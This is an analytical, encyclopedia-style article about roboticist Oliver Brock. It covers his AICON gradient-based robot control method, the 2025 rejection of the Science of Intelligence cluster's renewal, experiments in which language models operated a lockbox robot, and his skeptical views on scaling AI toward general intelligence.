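Methods of this kind usually get stuck when no small movement brings the goal closer. AICON often avoids this because an action's effect can travel through the network by several paths. One path may lead straight to the goal, while another leads to a change that would make the direct path usable. The program calculates a gradient for every path and follows only the steepest.

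Blocks World, a classic planning puzzle in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time, shows how this works. Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, but block C is on top of B. Let o(A,B) be 1 if A is on B and 0 otherwise, and let c(B) be 1 if nothing is on B and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimize is 1 − o(A,B). Stacking A on B works only if both blocks are clear, so the gradient for that action is −c(A)c(B) = −1 × 0 = 0, which means that trying it directly makes no progress toward the goal.

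The other path runs through c(B). Raising o(A,B) lowers the cost (a factor of −1), clearing B would let an attempted stacking move succeed (1), having C on B makes B less clear (−1), and removing C reduces o(C,B) (−1). The product is −1, so the robot removes C. Now c(B) is 1, there is nothing left to remove from B, and the gradient for stacking becomes −1. The robot then puts A on B, without ever having computed a sequence of moves.

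Mengers and Brock tested the method on 130 random puzzles with 10 to 30 blocks. It solved all of them, including some that needed at least 35 moves, and the number of moves came close to the minimum. The low number of moves is more impressive than the perfect success rate, because a robot can always put every block on the table and start again.

They also had a real robot open a drawer by 20 cm, using a camera in its hand and a force sensor in its wrist. Pulling has no effect until the hand holds the handle, so the steepest path first leads to grasping it. If the robot's estimate of the handle's position is uncertain, a grasp will probably fail, so the steepest path leads to moving the camera for another view. When someone pulled the drawer out of its hand, the robot looked for the handle and grasped it again without a programmed recovery routine.

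The robot failed in three of 70 trials, when the arm collided with itself or reached a posture in which it could no longer move in some direction. The model did not cover these problems. Mengers and Brock compared their approach with two planners. One followed a trajectory computed in advance and did poorly when its information was uncertain or someone disturbed the task. This is a weak comparison, since a fixed trajectory cannot work after someone moves the cabinet. The other planner used exploratory movements to improve its estimates. It performed well under uncertainty but poorly under large disturbances.

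The method cannot reliably handle tasks in which the robot must first move away from its goal, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, or in which a mistake is permanent. It also depends on knowledge that people supply. The robot removes C because Mengers and Brock wrote equations in which no block can be placed on a covered one. "No plan" is a fair description of what the robot does, but its designers had already done part of a planner's work by writing these equations.

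The paper won the Best Paper Award on Planning and Control at ICRA 2025, a large international robotics conference, and was a finalist for the robot learning award. According to IEEE ICRA's *ICRA 2025 Awards and Finalists* (2025), the jury chose it "for challenging the planning paradigm" with a feedback-driven method. The prize is good evidence that other roboticists value the method, but the jury did not assess whether animals work the same way. *A Robotics-Inspired Scanpath Model Reveals the Importance of Uncertainty* (2024) provides some early support for that idea, using AICON to model how people move their eyes while watching changing scenes.

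### The refusal of 2025

The cluster submitted its proposal for a second period, 2026 to 2032, in August 2024 and presented it to the DFG in Bonn on 30 January 2025. Leipzig University and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology had joined as partners. SCIoI's *Research Program* describes plans for one research unit to test the candidate principles on other species, tasks and cultures, and another to study how the principles interact.

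On 22 May 2025 the Excellence Commission, which consists of researchers and representatives of the federal and state governments, chose 70 of 98 proposals but rejected SCIoI's. Berlin's universities had submitted ten proposals and won funding for five, according to a written question from a member of the state parliament to the Berlin Senate (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin). The commission also rejected the proposal from UniSysCat, a catalysis cluster with funding since 2007.

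SCIoI called the decision a "temporary setback" and suggested that research across disciplines often challenges established structures. This may partly explain the decision, but the cluster offered no evidence for it, and Clusters of Excellence usually involve several disciplines. The Senate, which has an interest in praising Berlin's universities, answered on 3 July 2025 that both Berlin clusters were outstandingly successful and had lost in a tough competition. It planned no extra measures for the time being and pointed them to the Einstein Foundation Berlin, which funds research in the city. Neither SCIoI's statement nor the Senate's answer included the reviewers' reasons.

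Without those reasons, the refusal shows only that the commission preferred 70 other proposals, not how close SCIoI came or whether the commission doubted its past results, its new plan or something else. A good proposal can lose to better ones, and funding decisions do not determine whether experiments are right. That includes the 2018 approval, which the cluster won with a promising plan before it had any results.

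As of December 2026, the cluster has DFG funding for its wind-down until the end of 2027. Work on AICON has continued. In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities* (2026), a robot uses it to estimate the distance to a target from how the target shifts and changes size in the camera image. *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026) combines AICON with machine learning. AICON supplies the knowledge of how the world works, which the system keeps separate from the task.

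## What Brock says about artificial intelligence

Combining AICON with machine learning fits Brock's public position. He regards deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, as a lasting advance, but doubts that more of it will be enough to build machines with general human abilities. Most accounts of his talks are paraphrases by his own cluster, which shares his interests. The best source for his own words is the transcript of a March 2026 press briefing.

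### Talks up to 2024

Brock had doubts about artificial intelligence before ChatGPT was released. In an undated abstract for his talk *Robotics as the Path to Artificial Intelligence*, he described intelligence as a combination of physical, intellectual and social abilities, and named deep learning and soft robotics as recent progress. The talk probably dates from 2018 or 2019, because the attached biography lists him as both an IEEE Fellow and president of the Robotics: Science and Systems Foundation. In the abstract for another talk, Brock (2019) asked whether artificial intelligence lags behind biological intelligence because it lacks a body.

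By November 2021 he sounded more combative. He said that AI research had "stubbornly ignored" the interplay of brain, body and environment for 60 years, according to *Intelligence Without a Brain*, a summary by Matters of Activity, the Berlin research cluster that hosted him.

On 26 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Brock took part in a briefing for journalists on language models "between hype and controversy". The organizer, Science Media Center Germany, lists the event on its page about him but does not include his remarks. He also appeared on "Exzellent erklärt", a podcast about Germany's Clusters of Excellence. Science of Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* describes a conversation that ranged from IQ tests to emotional, physical and artificial intelligence.

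At TEDAI Vienna in October 2024, Brock presented active interconnections as a principle of intelligence. Science of Intelligence contrasts his approach with the mainstream emphasis on ever-larger networks and concludes that future AI "will not be built merely by scaling up machine learning". This wording is the cluster's, not Brock's, and it allows that scaling could still contribute.

### The 2025 lecture and the statements of 2026

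TUM (2025) announced that Brock would give the opening lecture for the Robotics Institute Germany on 30 October 2025. Science of Intelligence's *Robotics and AI Will Never Feel the Same Again* reports that he contrasted "small worlds", such as games and benchmarks with fixed rules, with the "large world", which keeps changing and which a robot can observe only in part. In this scheme, speaking fluently is a small-world skill. He said that intelligent systems carve suitable small worlds out of the large one, as a soft hand does by absorbing small errors in position, and he did not ask robots to model the whole large world.

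He returned to "Exzellent erklärt" with his AICON co-author Vito Mengers after the Science of Intelligence cluster lost its bid for renewal. According to the cluster's *Exploring the principles of intelligence*, the two called current AI impressive but thought that animals and people learn faster and apply their knowledge to new situations more easily.

Brock gave the March 2026 briefing in German with three other researchers. In Science Media Center Germany's *Stand der Robotikforschung in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), he divides the field into "LLM optimists", who expect large language models (LLMs) to reach the goal, and a skeptical minority of "people like me". He thinks language models matter to robotics mainly as an interface, because they handle natural language well. (The transcript doesn't name the speaker of this answer, but the moderator had put the question to Brock.) He also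 said that a robot may dance on a stage in China, but a five-year-old can come into the kitchen and help bake cookies.

When a journalist asked how a household robot could react sensibly to a broken glass, Brock answered that neither explicit programming, which roboticists have tried for sixty years, nor training on data would be enough alone. He said researchers would have to combine the two and add methods they have yet to discover. He called Elon Musk's forecast that robots will replace human labor on a large scale within five or six years "absolutely unserious", but conceded that it could come true if a scientific breakthrough led to very rapid progress.

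Brock therefore said Germany should match its competitors' spending and keep the funding open to new technologies, because the United States and China are far ahead in language models but Germany could lead in whatever comes next. This advice also suits his own position, since laboratories like his have a stronger case for funding if the decisive method is still undiscovered.

In a radio interview with the Berlin broadcaster rbb, online by May 2026, Brock discussed videos of robots doing kung fu and backflips. "Nothing fundamentally new has happened," he says in Science of Intelligence's English version, *Robots that dance, but can't pour juice*. Angela Schöllig, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich, had already expressed a different view at the March briefing. She said that the robots' show at the Chinese New Year had impressed researchers too, because so many machines had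 to work reliably at once. But she agreed with Brock that such shows involve little contact with objects, which is the harder problem.

### The argument

Brock has not set out his case as a formal argument, but his statements amount to this:

1. Perceiving a cluttered room and handling the things in it are easy for people and hard for machines, whereas chess and language are hard for people and comparatively easy for machines.
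2. The skills that machines find hard depend on the body and its surroundings as well as on computation.
3. A machine with general intelligence would need these skills.
4. Larger networks trained on more data will not acquire them, because such networks only fill in between examples they have already seen.
5. Larger networks and more data will therefore not produce general intelligence by themselves.

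The first step is Moravec's paradox, which roboticists including Hans Moravec formulated in the 1980s. It describes the history of AI well but is a poor guide to its limits. Language was hard for computers until researchers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, so a hard task can become easy. The second step is also open to objection, because a network could learn to control a soft hand and benefit from its mechanics. The third is partly a matter of definition. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth.

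### Language models and the lockbox

Brock's group has also tested language models on the lockbox. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) let OpenAI's o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, choose the moves for the laboratory's lockbox robot, again on a box with four moving parts. After each move, o1 received a color photograph, a photograph with depth information, or a text giving the true position of every part. It had ten trials with each kind of input, and up to 20 moves in each trial to open the box.

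The model succeeded in eight of the ten trials in each condition. All eight successes came within 11 moves with photographs, but took up to 15 with text. This is odd because o1 misread the result of about 22% of its moves from the photographs and only 5% from the text. The group's earlier search procedure, modeled on human players, always opened the box and reached an 80% success rate within nine moves, but it was designed for lockboxes, whereas o1 had only a page of instructions.

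Ten trials are too few to show that photographs are better, so Zenkri and Brock ran a simulation to test whether the misreadings themselves were helping. They used GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and gave it a false report of its last move with a set probability, from 0% to 60%. It solved seven of 30 puzzles with accurate reports and 20 of 30 at a 40% error rate.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it reflects badly on GPT-4o because the model did best when the reports gave it almost no information. Reports with a 50% error rate would be no more informative than coin tosses, and these had a 40% error rate.

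Zenkri and Brock think the false reports broke up loops, in which the model repeated a sequence of three or more moves. When a part is stuck, a failed attempt changes nothing, and the model tends to respond to the same situation with the same moves. Loops appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and were roughly a quarter less common at the 40% error rate. Across the trials, more loops went with fewer successes (a correlation of −0.69), but this may be partly because a failed trial runs for all 20 moves and so has more room for repetition than one that ends early.

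At the March briefing, Brock described the same behavior as "a kind of stubbornness," in which a model can ignore that something has already failed and keep trying it. He added that some models produce endless sentences that make no sense when a problem is too hard for them. The paper supports the first observation but not his further claim that these limitations have not improved from one model to the next.

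Both models date from 2024, and Zenkri and Brock call it an open question whether newer ones behave the same way. They had access to newer models, since they acknowledge using ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for help with the text. Brock may have been thinking of another study, *How far are LLMs from AGI?*, which he and Zenkri published at the German Robotics Conference the week after the briefing. In their later paper they cite it only as preliminary evidence that the layout of the box did not cause the results.

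The results of an outside test are broadly consistent with this. *Butter-Bench* (2025) put language models in control of a robot and found that they struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and with understanding people. Models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world did no better.

### The case for more data

These tests leave much of the fourth step untested. *Butter-Bench* explains that companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide the work between two networks. A language model decides what to do, and a second model, trained to turn images and instructions into movements, carries it out. In the lockbox experiment, o1 only chose the actions, and the group's existing software moved the arm. The experiment is therefore evidence about how language models choose actions, but it cannot show whether a network could learn to handle objects from data.

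Figure's latest humanoid robot empties a dishwasher. Tamim Asfour of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology called such progress remarkable at a briefing in March, but pointed out that the company had reported it in YouTube videos, not scientific papers. He also said that a fully autonomous household robot was still a long way off.

Schöllig made the best case for data at the briefing, although she does not think scale alone is enough. She said researchers have nothing better than methods that learn from data for understanding an unfamiliar room. Self-driving cars work well because their developers collected so much data from exactly the streets where the cars drive. She admitted that videos of people cannot teach a robot what it feels like to grasp a cup, but she expects combining video, recordings from real robots and simulation to close much of the gap.

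Marc Toussaint of TU Berlin, who worked with Brock on the 2017 lockbox study, is also optimistic. He predicted in Science Media Center Germany's *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* in 2023 that the methods behind language models would spread beyond language. He had helped develop PaLM-E, a language model that also takes in images and robot sensor readings.

Replying to Schöllig, Brock agreed that robots need several kinds of data, but said that the choice of examples matters as much as their number. If a thousand people demonstrate the same task, the robot gets roughly the same information a thousand times and sees few of the rare cases where something goes wrong. He said there were signs that networks trained on robot data interpolate, in effect replaying what they have seen, instead of building a model of the world, and that they cannot transfer what they have seen to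 a new situation.

This is his strongest point, and the example of self-driving cars partly supports it, since their success depended on data from the right environment. But it is more an argument for better data than against learning from data. If developers can collect the rare cases, or simulate them convincingly, the objection is much weaker. Brock cited no study for his claim about interpolation, and the claim needs one, because a robot trained only on data would refute it by handling truly unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar kitchens.

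### Proofs without a body

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems without bodies proved mathematical theorems that human mathematicians had long failed to prove. Their success is consistent with Moravec's paradox, which suggests that machines will master abstract reasoning before housework. Brock had said in March that intellectual abilities are much easier to transfer to machines than physical ones. Mathematics is also a small world in his sense, with fixed rules and answers that a computer can often check.

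The proofs do count against a broader reading of his views. In the rbb interview, according to Science of Intelligence, he described language models as statistical systems that predict likely words without grasping meaning as people do. Even if that is accurate, they can evidently produce new and correct mathematics. If intelligence includes what mathematicians do, a machine can have a good deal of it without a body. Brock can still maintain that general intelligence also requires physical skill, but this is narrower than the claim that intelligence depends on having a body.

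### Changes since 2023, and the question of risk

Brock's statements in 2026 do not reverse the position he took in his 2019 and 2021 talks. Without his remarks from the January 2023 briefing, which would be the best point of comparison on language models, it is unclear whether ChatGPT changed his mind about anything. He has become less specific about what he thinks AI is missing. In 2019 he suggested a body, in 2024 active interconnections, and in 2026 technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

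Brock has made only passing remarks about the dangers of AI in these talks and interviews. In the 2019 abstract, he joked that he would rather copy the abilities of cockatoos than build an "apocalyptic robotic overlord". At the 2026 briefing, he called it a little unsettling that language models fail in ways researchers cannot explain, but reassuring that they are still too limited to have much physical effect on the world through robots. He was talking about robots in the near future, so the remark is little evidence of his view on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His policy proposals at the briefing concerned research funding. Asfour and the surgical robotics researcher Stefanie Speidel raised standards and regulation, but Brock did not comment on either. His position on regulation cannot be inferred from his doubts about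 the hype, since someone who expects slow progress in robotics could still favor strict rules for AI.
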